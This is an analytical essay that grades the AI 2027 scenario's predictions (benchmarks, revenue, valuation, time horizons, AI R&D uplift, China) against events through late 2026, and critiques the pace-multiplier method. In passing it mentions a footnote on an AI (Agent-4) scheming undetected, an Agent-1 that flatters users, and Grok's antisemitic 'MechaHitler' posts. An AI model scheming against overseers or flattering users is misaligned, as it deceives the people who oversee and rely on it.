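AI 2027 includes only some of its checkpoints in the story itself. The prediction of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which an AI has to fix real problems in open-source software, is in a footnote. Neither the narrative nor its footnotes contain the $500 billion valuation for June 2025, the $18 billion in annualised revenue for 2025, or the $55 billion in revenue and $2.5 trillion valuation for 2026. Those figures appear in the AI Futures Project's early 2026 review of the 2025 predictions, and presumably come from the charts that accompany each chapter.

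The valuations fit the text of AI 2027, in which OpenBrain reaches $1 trillion during 2025. The review's figure of 1.9 for AI R&D uplift at the end of 2026 also fits the text, in which uplift is 1.5 in early 2026 and the latest version of Agent-1 can double the pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027.

The sources disagree about the revenue predicted for 2026. A panel of key figures on the *AI 2027* website lists $35 billion for OpenBrain that year. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, predicts $45 billion for the leading company, with revenue reaching a rate of $50 billion a year by the end of 2026. The review's $55 billion is also an annualised rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company that rate is higher than the year's total, which probably explains why Dean has only $14 billion for 2025 where the review has $18 billion. It can't explain the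 difference between $35 billion and $45 billion, since both are totals for the same year. Whether a company that took in $40 billion in 2026 was ahead of or behind schedule would therefore depend on which total was used.

The table lists the main predictions and sorts them by how easy they are to grade. "Number" means a quantity with a date, "event" means an event with a date, and "loose" means a description too vague to grade.

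| Date | Checkpoint | Kind | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Coding agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Number | Footnote |
| Mid-2025 | Agents score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks | Number | Footnote |
| Mid-2025 | Personal-assistant agents "struggle to get widespread usage" | Loose | Story |
| June 2025 | The leading company is worth $500 billion | Number | AI Futures Project's review |
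| 2025 | Its annualised revenue reaches about $18 billion | Number | AI Futures Project's review |
| Late 2025 | Its latest public model took 10^27 FLOP to train | Number | Story |
| By early 2026 | It is worth $1 trillion, and yearly datacentre spending is $400 billion | Number | Footnote |
| Early 2026 | AI R&D uplift is 1.5 | Number | Story |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 scores 80% on OSWorld and 85% on Cybench, a hacking test | Number | Footnote |
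| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalise AI research and creates a central site for it | Event | Story |
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Event | Story |
| Late 2026 | The job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil" | Loose | Story |
| 2026 | The leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue and is worth $2.5 trillion | Number | AI Futures Project's review |
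| End of 2026 | AI R&D uplift is 1.9 | Number | AI Futures Project's review |
| End of 2026 | The 80% time horizon for coding is about three working weeks | Number | AI Futures Project's review |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | Event | Story |
| March 2027 | OpenBrain has a superhuman coder | Event | Story |
| August 2027 | It has a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best humans at all the mental work of AI research but is faster and cheaper | Event | Milestone list |
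| December 2027 | It has superintelligence, far better than the best human at every cognitive task (race ending) | Event | Milestone list |

The website originally showed a curve for the time horizon checkpoint that contained a mistake, and the team replaced it in December 2025. The figure of three working weeks comes from the model behind the scenario, so a grader who uses the original curve will get a different answer.

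### Three checkpoints up close

The June 2025 valuation is very easy to grade. The grader only has to choose a real company to stand in for OpenBrain and look up what investors paid for its shares. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out and $500 billion in October 2025, so the prediction came true about four months late. Grading would be harder if Google took the lead, because its AI work has no separate valuation. Dean noticed the same problem with revenue and says his projections would then cover only the AI part of the larger company.

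Even predictions with numbers can be hard to grade. AI companies often keep secret how much computation went into their models, so outsiders have to estimate whether one took 10^27 FLOP. An uplift of 1.9 is harder still to grade, because even the company that has it can only estimate it.

In AI 2027, China's General Secretary, who had viewed software companies with suspicion, commits to a big push on AI in mid-2026. He sets up a system for companies to share information and starts a year-long process to merge the best researchers into one group led by "DeepCent", an invented company. The government creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant for a huge new datacentre. The group already uses almost 50% of China's AI computing power, and over 80% of new chips go to the zone.

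A grader should score the claims in this passage separately. A forced merger of Chinese AI companies and a giant datacentre at Tianwan would both be hard to hide. If China merged its companies but built the datacentre somewhere else, the passage would be wrong about the site but right about policy, which matters far more. Outsiders could only estimate the percentages. The phrase "set in motion" is the hardest part to grade, because a government could start a nationalisation in secret, and for months after the date a defender of the scenario could claim that this had happened. The fairest test is probably whether there is clear public evidence of a merger by mid-2027, when AI 2027 says the process should be complete.

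The footnotes sometimes show how likely the authors thought an event was. They were "not at all confident" about the type of contract the Pentagon uses to hire OpenBrain, and chose one to be concrete. They also thought it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming, although in the story somebody does. It would be unfair to mark either detail as a failed prediction without mentioning these footnotes.

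AI 2027 says that agents "struggle to get widespread usage", but it doesn't say how many users would count as widespread, or over what period. If 5 million people had used an agent every week in the summer of 2025, one grader could call that a struggle compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, and another could call it a success for a new product. The AI Futures Project marked the claim as correct, and most people would probably agree, but it is hard to say what would have made it wrong. A gradable version might have been that fewer than 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users would use an agent in any week before October 2025.

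In its late 2025 chapter, AI 2027 makes a similarly vague prediction that companies will "frequently" update their models instead of ever finishing their training. A commenter below the AI Futures Project's review had taken this to mean retraining every day or week, and gave the prediction a B or B-minus. The group itself treated more frequent releases as confirmation.

### What was already true

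Some of the statements *AI 2027* makes about late 2025 were already true when it was published in April 2025. The longest is a passage on how OpenBrain writes down the rules its model should follow and trains the model to follow them. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published such rules, and the AI Futures Project concedes that the passage "was already true at the time we published". *AI 2027* also predicts that the best agents will cost hundreds of dollars a month. Its note on that sentence lists OpenAI's $200 plan and Devin, a coding agent, at $500.

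The outcomes of other checkpoints were already partly known. Dean dates the training of Agent-0, the model with 10^27 FLOP, from October 2024 to May 2025, so by his schedule most of it was over when the scenario appeared. The scenario also predicted $400 billion of datacentre spending, and Dean notes that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had already announced spending plans for 2025, which add up to $320 billion. Companies can cut their plans, so this prediction could still have failed, but it was much safer than the one for SWE-bench, where the best score was then about 72%.

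### Why 2027 depends on coding

Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In 2027, AI starts to speed up the research that produces better AI, so the scenario projects faster progress than those trends would give. This speed-up, or AI R&D uplift, rises from 3 in January to 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. Dean's average for the last quarter of the year is 2,000.

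New chips account for little of this. In Dean's projections, the leading company has only about twice as much computing power in the last quarter of 2027 as in the first. It gives a bigger share of that to experiments, so computing power for experiments grows about fivefold, which is still tiny next to the rise in uplift. Nearly all of the acceleration therefore has to come from AI doing the research, in four steps:

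1. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 produce training data and help to discover better methods. One method lets a model reason in long lists of numbers, which hold far more information than written text. Another lets a model spend a great deal of computation on a problem, then trains a new model to reach the same answer cheaply, and repeats the process.
2. These methods produce Agent-3, the superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times. Uplift still rises only to 4, because experiments need chips and because Agent-3 has poor "research taste", meaning judgement about what to study and which experiments to run.
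3. OpenBrain uses all this cheap coding to build training exercises in which many copies of Agent-3 work together on research problems. This teaches the missing skills and leads to Agent-4.
4. About 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week and design Agent-5.

The third step is the most doubtful. AI 2027 acknowledges that research taste is harder to train than programming, because a computer can check whether code works, while a research decision may take months to prove good or bad. If the exercises failed, OpenBrain would have a superhuman coder and an uplift of about 4. AI 2027 estimates that this would only double the overall speed of AI progress, because uplift measures only algorithmic progress. A reader could therefore accept the March 2027 checkpoint and still reject the December one.

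AI 2027 dated the later milestones by estimating how long each step would take if only humans worked on the software, and then how much AI would speed it up. If humans would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, an average speedup of tenfold would cut that to just under five months, about the gap between March and August in the story. A fourfold average would cut it to a year.

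AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* uses two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive. One extends METR's time horizon trend. The other estimates when AI will max out RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then adds time for the differences between such tests and real work. *AI 2027* notes that the horizon had doubled every four months since 2024. Its March 2027 date depends on that trend continuing to speed up, in which case AI could by then do tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability.

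A steady four-month doubling of the time horizon isn't fast enough to produce the superhuman coder by March 2027. Six doublings in two years would turn a horizon of one hour into 64 hours, or less than two working weeks. Reaching a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, or one every 2.2 months on average. The March 2027 date therefore depends on the doubling time getting shorter, and AI's help with research before then is one reason to expect this. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a lower estimate of that help and, in significant part for this reason, puts full coding automation about three to five years later than their earlier model did.

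If the superhuman coder arrives late, almost everything after it is delayed too, including the AGI announcement, the leaked memo and the committee's vote. Many of the earlier checkpoints do not depend on it. The protest in Washington, for example, only requires that people fear for their jobs. Dean describes his forecasts of chip production and chip ownership as relatively independent of the story, but his revenue projections depend far more on its rapid progress.

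AI 2027 said that the progress it assigned to 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. The year's events would take about ten weeks at the fastest pace and last until the end of 2031 at the slowest.

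## How did its authors grade the predictions for 2025?

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared what *AI 2027* had predicted for 2025 with what had happened by 31 December. The AI Futures Project summarized the measurable predictions as coming true at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and most of the descriptive ones as on schedule. The 65% averages very different results. Revenue was ahead of the scenario and AI R&D uplift was far behind it. The result for the time horizon depended on which of two curves was treated as the prediction.

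### The pace multiplier

Spicer had marked each claim in the 2021 essay as right, wrong or somewhere in between. Lifland and Kokotajlo wanted a grade they could use to adjust their forecasts, so they estimated a "pace multiplier", which is how fast events were moving compared with their scenario. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, 2 means they are moving twice as fast, and 0.5 means half as fast.

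The simplest way to calculate one is to divide the time the story allowed for a change by the time it really took:

> pace multiplier = months in the scenario ÷ months in reality

In the story, for example, OpenAI's valuation rises from $300 billion to $500 billion in two months, from the start of April 2025 to the start of June. The actual rise took six months, until October, so it happened at 2 ÷ 6, or about one third, of the predicted pace.

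That figure is rough. Counting to the end of June instead of the beginning gives 3 ÷ 6, or one half, and Lifland and Kokotajlo's figure of 44% lies between the two. Valuations also change only when investors buy shares at a new price, so a grader who checked in mid-June would have found OpenAI still at $300 billion and calculated a pace of zero.

If reality hasn't reached the target yet, a grader can compare the amount of progress instead. Suppose a scenario predicts that a company's revenue will quadruple in a year, but it only doubles. The company has added a third of the predicted increase. But its revenue has doubled once instead of twice, so its pace measured in doublings is 0.5. For anything that grows exponentially, comparing doublings is usually fairer.

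Lifland and Kokotajlo describe their method in four steps. They write a detailed scenario, wait, and check whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely". If events are on track, they estimate how fast events are moving relative to the scenario and shift their forecasts earlier or later to match. The third step requires judgement, because a speed multiplier doesn't show whether events are on track.

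The table gives the main results. The pace for SWE-bench Verified is a recalculation from the scores.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | About 0.2 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
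| 80% time horizon for coding | Two different curves | METR's measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Computing power (seven predictions) | Various | Mostly on schedule, except perhaps the largest training run | Mostly near 1 |
| AI R&D uplift | Rising through 2025 | At the end of 2025, roughly what the authors had assumed for the start | 0.17 |

### The benchmark scores

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario predicted a rise of 13 points by the middle of the year, but the score that Lifland and Kokotajlo counted, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, was only 2.5 points higher. They called this "surprisingly slow". Other forecasters also overestimated progress. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the forecast for the end of the year was 88%, but the result was 80.9%.

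A model's score also depends on the software around it and on how many attempts it gets. A comment in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* gives about 67% for Opus 4, the previous version, running in a very simple agent. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review by an outside reader, reports 80% for Opus 4.1. The forecast was too high by 5 to 18 points, depending on which score is used.

*AI 2027* did better on OSWorld, the test of basic computer tasks. OpenAI's Operator agent had scored 38%, and the scenario predicted 65% by mid-2025. According to the same comment in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the best result on 4 August, counting every kind of system, was 60%, so scores had risen about four fifths as much as predicted. *Checking in on AI-2027* records a score above the forecast on 3 October, so the prediction came true a few months late.

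In February 2026, after the grading, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the test was no longer a good measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the test. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

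The audit shows that the low score partly reflects the test, so it's impossible to say exactly how far coding ability fell short of the forecast. It found faulty checks in 59.4% of 138 problems, which is 82 problems, or about 16% of the test. A model that failed only those 82 would score just under 84%, below the 85% that *AI 2027* predicted. This isn't a strict ceiling, because a faulty check may still accept some correct solutions, and a model can pass one by remembering the expected answer. Having seen the problems before would also push scores up.

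### Money and computing power

Revenue was the clearest success among the numerical predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the scores for revenue and valuation to get 80%. Valuation scored 44%, so revenue must have scored about 116%.

Revenue was higher than predicted and valuation lower because investors paid less for each dollar of revenue than the scenario assumed. In *AI 2027*, the leading company is worth $1 trillion by early 2026, about 55 times its annualised revenue at the end of 2025. OpenAI's $500 billion valuation was 25 times its revenue. The scenario's higher multiple makes sense if its investors can see that AI is about to speed up dramatically. Real investors also expected fast growth, but not as fast as the scenario's investors did.

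Most of the predictions about computing power were close to correct. The possible exception was the size of the largest training run. *AI 2027* gives a figure of 10^27 FLOP for Agent-0, 50 times its figure for GPT-4. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model substantially bigger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025, before the scenario came out.

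They stress that this guess is extremely uncertain, because companies don't publish the figures. But it fits outsiders' belief that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably all developed from the same base model, which would mean that OpenAI made much of its progress in 2025 by training an existing model further.

### Two curves for the time horizon

*AI 2027*'s website originally showed a faulty curve for the 80% time horizon, which did not match the model that the team had used to forecast the superhuman coder. METR's measurements were moving at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that curve, but 1.04 times the pace predicted by a curve taken from the model itself.

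The second curve comes from the team's model, which produces many possible futures in which the superhuman coder arrives at different times. Lifland and Kokotajlo took the futures in which it arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story, and used a central one as the prediction. They also adjusted the comparison for the changes METR made to its task set in January 2026.

There is a good argument for using the corrected curve, since the drawing mistake did not reflect what the team expected. But readers in April 2025 could see only the misdrawn curve, and the team replaced it in December, when most of the year's results were already in. Choosing a central curve also takes some judgement, because many different curves lead to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo were right to publish both multipliers. They add that their newer forecasting model would have given a result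 between the two if they had used it in April 2025.

The newer model also shows how loosely the story's dates determine its time horizons. On the old model's curve, the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 is about three working weeks, or 120 hours. On a curve they adjusted by hand in the newer model to match the speed of *AI 2027*, it is about a working year, or roughly 2,000 hours, which is 17 times as long (about four doublings). In a comment on the grading, one reader asked which curve was the prediction. Both are compatible with the story, so a grader has to choose one before looking at the result.

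### Why AI R&D uplift scored so low

AI R&D uplift had the lowest multiplier, 0.17, just below SWE-bench Verified. Uplift is important because the scenario's acceleration in 2027 depends on it. The multiplier is low more because the estimate of uplift at the start of 2025 was revised than because of what happened during the year.

When the team wrote *AI 2027*, they thought AI tools were already speeding up research noticeably. Three months after they published it, METR released a trial that suggested otherwise. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source programmers. On average, the programmers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

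Each programmer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each job. When they could, they were free to use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, and reported their own working times. They also recorded their screens, which let the researchers check that they had followed the rules.

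The programmers defined the jobs before the coin flip, so the trial avoids a weakness of earlier studies that counted lines of code or finished pieces of work. AI can raise both numbers without getting more done, for instance by writing longer code or splitting one job into three.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Expressed as coding uplift, where 1 means no effect, they expected about 1.3, thought they had got 1.25, and got about 0.84. Outside experts predicted larger cuts in time than the programmers did. Economists predicted 39% and machine learning researchers 38%, an uplift of about 1.6 in both cases.

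Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, and found evidence that five contributed to it, evidence against six, and unclear evidence on the other ten. Some causes were specific to the setting, where the programmers knew their code extremely well and their projects had very high standards. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that AI tools were useless to other programmers, or that later models would be. The trial also did not study staff at AI companies, whose work *AI 2027* made predictions about.

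Even so, Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the beginning of the story. An invented example shows how this kind of revision affects the multiplier. Suppose a forecaster believes that uplift is 1.2 today and predicts that it will be 1.5 in a year. At the end of the year, she learns that it was really 1.05 at the start and is now 1.2. The pace is 0 if she measures from her original starting estimate, but 0.5 if she measures from the corrected one, because uplift has risen by 0.15 and she had predicted a rise of 0.30.

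Lifland and Kokotajlo used their original starting point in grading. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project wrote that this "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh. Kokotajlo has since made the point more strongly, saying that uplift rose about as steeply as they had expected, but from a lower level.

That is a fair defence of the prediction about 2025, but reality is still behind the scenario's schedule. An AI company with an uplift of 1.2 makes slower progress than one with 1.5, even if its uplift is rising quickly, so a lower starting point delays everything that depends on it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also concedes the delay, but adds that "pace" is an awkward way to express it.

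The estimates for the end of 2025 are weak as well. Anthropic surveyed its technical staff and got a median coding uplift of 2. Participants in METR's trial overestimated their own uplift by a factor of about 1.5, which is a reason to distrust Anthropic's figure. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, the true figure was about 1.3, though there is no particular reason to expect the same error at a different company with better tools. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI was speeding up research engineering by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026. Uplift for AI R&D as a whole would be lower than any estimate for coding alone. *AI 2027* predicted that this overall uplift would be 1.5 in early 2026.

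### How fifteen results became 65%

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions. The mean of the 15 multipliers is 75%, and the median is 84%. For their headline figure, they first combined the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue and valuation, and then combined the categories. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on whether they used means or medians, and they summarized it as roughly 65%.

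Grouping the predictions by category matters because seven of the 15 were about computing power, where the scenario did well. The median of 15 numbers is the eighth highest, so if those seven predictions had the seven highest multipliers, the median would be the best result among the other eight. Grouping stops a single subject from deciding the outcome just because the team made many predictions about it.

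Lifland and Kokotajlo also argue that computing power is less informative than the other categories. Most of their uncertainty is about how capable an AI will be for a given amount of computing power, and they can measure capability more directly. Their reasoning is sensible, and they are unlikely to have chosen this method to flatter themselves, because it gave them a lower grade than the alternatives.

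Grouping the predictions into categories can give too much weight to one doubtful number. The uplift estimate is a guess, but it counts for far more in an average of categories than in an average of 15 predictions. The choice between the two time horizon curves also matters more. In an average of five equally weighted categories, using 0.66 instead of 1.04 would lower the result by almost eight percentage points.

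The 65% figure depends on which predictions the grader thinks matter most, so it isn't a measurement in the way that a time horizon is. Somebody who thinks revenue is the best sign of AI's usefulness would say that reality was ahead of the scenario, while somebody who cares only about AI speeding up AI research would say that it was far behind. In August 2026 the team graded the scenario again, using a different set of predictions, and got 70–90%.

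The cutoff at the end of 2025 also left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in early February, a few days before the grading. The AI Futures Project told a reader that including them would probably not have changed the result much, but that nobody had measured their time horizons yet.

### Turning the pace into new dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the multiplier to work out when the story's main events would happen if everything continued at the same speed. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence fills 2027. It begins 21 months after April 2025 and ends 33 months after. At 65% of the pace:

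- the takeoff begins after 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months, in December 2027
- it ends after 33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months, in June 2029

This matches the grading's range of "late-2027 to mid-2029". The takeoff lengthens from 12 months to about 18. The same calculation moves the superhuman coder from March 2027 in the scenario to about March 2028. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, likewise expected coding automation in 2028 if events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, and described events as close to being on track.

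The other averages give different dates. The table applies the same calculation to them.

| Pace | How to get it | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The story itself | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 84% | Median of 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | Mean of 15 predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | Headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% | Lowest of the category averages | April 2028 | December 2029 |

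Paces of 84% and 58% both come from the same set of results, but the choice between them moves the start of the takeoff by 11 months and its end by 17 months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo did not think the simple conversion was right and put the takeoff later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Progress in 2025 depended on AI companies adding chips and researchers very quickly, and the two forecasters expected this growth to slow in the following years. The 2025 pace would therefore be too fast for the years before AI can do much of the research itself.

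To estimate the delay, they first set up their forecasting model so that the takeoff came at the dates from the simple conversion, assuming that chips and staff kept growing at the old rate. Then they put the expected slowdown back in and noted the new dates. The post's links to the versions with and without the slowdown have the same address, so readers can't use them to compare the two. The model leaves out AI's help in designing better chips, which would shorten the takeoff.

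The adjustment leaves another weakness in the conversion, which stretches the whole story by one factor. This assumes that if 2025 and 2026 run at 65% of the predicted speed, so will 2027, when AI does most of the research. The results for 2025 can't support that assumption, since AI did very little research on its own that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't rely on the conversion alone. At the time, Kokotajlo expected full coding automation in 2029 and a takeoff of only about a year, while Lifland expected coding automation in the early 2030s and a takeoff of about two years.

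### The descriptive predictions

For the parts of the story without numbers, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote a short comment on each passage. They didn't use a scale, and the comments don't count toward the 65%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the passages about agents correct. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, its announcement opened with an animation of the agent booking a trip on Expedia, which is close to the burrito order in the story. The scenario also said that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not see agents being used this way especially often, but thought the prediction was correct in spirit because people did let agents work more independently. They also thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than the story suggested.

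The prediction about the race between companies was more clearly wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the best American company was zero to two months ahead, while the scenario had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. A reader objected that they had not named the company, and that there might be no single leader, since different companies were ahead in different things. If so, the story is wrong about more than the size of the gap, because much of its plot depends on one company being far enough ahead to choose whether to slow down.

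The same reader noticed an error that was missing from the grading. The story gives the impression that OpenBrain will keep its best model to itself for months, but in reality customers seemed to get new coding models only about a month after the companies' own staff. The AI Futures Project agreed and called the omission an oversight. The error belongs in the grading because in the story's 2027 the public knows little of what OpenBrain's internal models can do.

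Another reader asked why the passages about Agent-1 had done so well when no such model seemed to exist. He read the April 2025 graph as showing Agent-1 with an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work, far beyond any model available in early 2026. The passages describe Agent-1 as a good research assistant and a capable hacker that flatters its users, and weaker models can fit that description too. A descriptive prediction can therefore come true on time even when the technology behind it is late, which may partly explain why these predictions did better than the numerical ones.

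Lifland and Kokotajlo were more cautious about hacking. They considered AI very strong at assisting human hackers but weren't sure how much it could do alone. On biological weapons, they wrote that the prediction of substantial help to terrorists seemed on track, because OpenAI had raised its rating of its models' biological capabilities to "High" and Anthropic had adopted its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because both steps were precautions and neither showed that a terrorist could build a weapon with a chatbot's help. As a commenter pointed out, Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for those safeguards.

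Grok is the most awkward case. *AI 2027* said that in late 2025 there would no longer be incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic messages on X. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that this was just as extreme, and called it a "potential counterexample". They hesitated because a footnote in the scenario limits the prediction to behaviour that users had not encouraged, and users had partly prompted Grok's posts. The footnote was there from the start, but Grok was a public product and users hadn't provoked everything it wrote, so the prediction deserves half a mark at most.

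## How do the predictions for 2026 stand?

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead graded *AI 2027* again in August 2026. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which predictions they counted and how they averaged them. They thought the chapter on early 2026 was close to what happened and the one on mid-2026 was mostly wrong. They also judged that AI R&D uplift was still well behind schedule. Less than three months later, they concluded from a METR investigation inside Anthropic that it was ahead of schedule.

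### Comparing August with February

The change from February's headline figure of 65% does not by itself show that AI progress had sped up, because the team also changed the list of predictions. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing-power predictions for late 2025 because these were old. They left out the computing budget of DeepCent, the story's leading Chinese company, because they had too little data on its real counterpart. They also estimated uplift separately for models the public can use and models that companies keep for their own staff. *AI 2027* has figures for both, but in February the team had compared the same estimate with both figures.

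Removing old predictions makes sense if the aim is to know how fast AI is moving now, since nothing that happens in 2026 can change a score from mid-2025. But SWE-bench Verified had one of the worst results in February, so removing it raises the average without any new evidence. In the February results, the pace was about 0.2 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.8 for revenue and valuation, 1.04 for the time horizon (on the corrected curve), about 1 for computing power and 0.17 for uplift. Those five numbers average roughly 64%, or 75% without SWE-bench Verified.

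Depending on the averaging method, the February results ranged from 58% to 84% and the August results from 70% to 90%, so the two ranges overlap considerably. Reality may have caught up slightly with the scenario in the first half of 2026, but the two gradings are too different to confirm it.

### Coding, China and public attention

The scenario's chapter on early 2026 is titled "Coding Automation", and the team called it "very on-point". That seems right about the subject, since Anthropic's staff estimated in an internal survey in April that AI sped up coding by a factor of 4 on average. The chapter's number was less accurate. It gives OpenBrain an uplift of 1.5 for AI research as a whole, and in August the team still thought that real uplift was far below the scenario's.

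In the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese leadership starts to merge the country's AI projects and directs most new chips to one site. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged that this had not yet happened. They wrote that they aren't experts on China but would probably have heard if it had. The merger isn't due to finish until mid-2027, but the leadership's decision to give AI priority for chips should have been visible sooner.

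Two details in the same chapter did better. The scenario has Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number, the gap was about four months. The team suspected that the index understates the gap, because a four-month gap would mean China already had a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had built earlier in the year, and they doubted that it did. They still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power, but admitted that they had no good sense of the real amount.

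The scenario was too optimistic about security. In it, OpenBrain has reached SL3 by mid-2026, which on the think tank RAND's five-step scale means protection against organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees. Lifland and his colleagues weren't sure how to fit AI agents into a scale designed for human attackers, but they judged that OpenAI and Anthropic did not deserve the rating because they were not yet secure against such agents. They thought the companies might have done better if the prediction had been only about protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft.

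The team's largest error was about public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds. They predicted a rise in a survey measure, but the survey showed no progress. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. They may be right. If a poll asks people to name the country's biggest problem, for example, AI can come up in far more conversations without displacing the cost of living. But the team chose the survey before knowing the result, while their impression of AI's prominence comes from people who work on AI all day. It would be better to keep the failed prediction and add a second measure for the future.

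The August grading could not cover the events of late 2026, such as the protest in Washington, because their dates had not arrived.

### The figures for the end of the year

The AI Futures Project published no further full grading between August and mid-November, but newer evidence bears on most of the scenario's numbers for the end of 2026. The evidence on revenue comes largely from leaks. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In late September, Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion, also citing unnamed sources. If either report is right, the leading company passed the predicted $55 billion months early.

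Valuation is again behind the scenario. At the end of September, OpenAI was still seeking funding at a $1.4 trillion valuation (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*), compared with $2.5 trillion in the scenario. From $300 billion in April 2025, OpenAI's target would be about 2.2 doublings, while the scenario's figure requires about 3.1. The target was about 20 times annualised revenue, compared with about 45 times in the scenario. This could change quickly, because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares on the stock market, where the price moves every day.

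The newest evidence on time horizon and uplift comes from two November publications. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizon forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) works out what METR's investigation of Anthropic implies about uplift.

| Measure | Scenario's figure | Newest evidence | Source and date (2026) | Quality of the evidence |
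|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | Above $65 billion (Anthropic); near $70 billion (OpenAI) | Reuters, 17 August; Axios, 29 September | Leaked |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | $1.4 trillion, sought by OpenAI | Reuters, 29 September | Leaked; deal not complete |
| 80% time horizon for coding | About three working weeks (120 hours) | 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview | Naam, 21 November | Measured, but on a model from early 2026 |
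| AI R&D uplift | 1.9 | About 2.4 at Anthropic, recalculated from an overall speedup of 1.7 | Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Estimated; Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| China's share of AI computing power | 12% (mid-2026) | Authors still think 12% reasonable | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 16 August | Not measured |

### Time horizon

The time horizon prediction appears to be failing badly, but the comparison uses Claude Mythos Preview, an old model by the standards of late 2026, and METR can't measure its successors properly. The predicted three working weeks is 30 times the 4 hours that Naam gives for Mythos Preview at 80% success, or nearly five doublings. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that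 are too long for the model, and it has very few.

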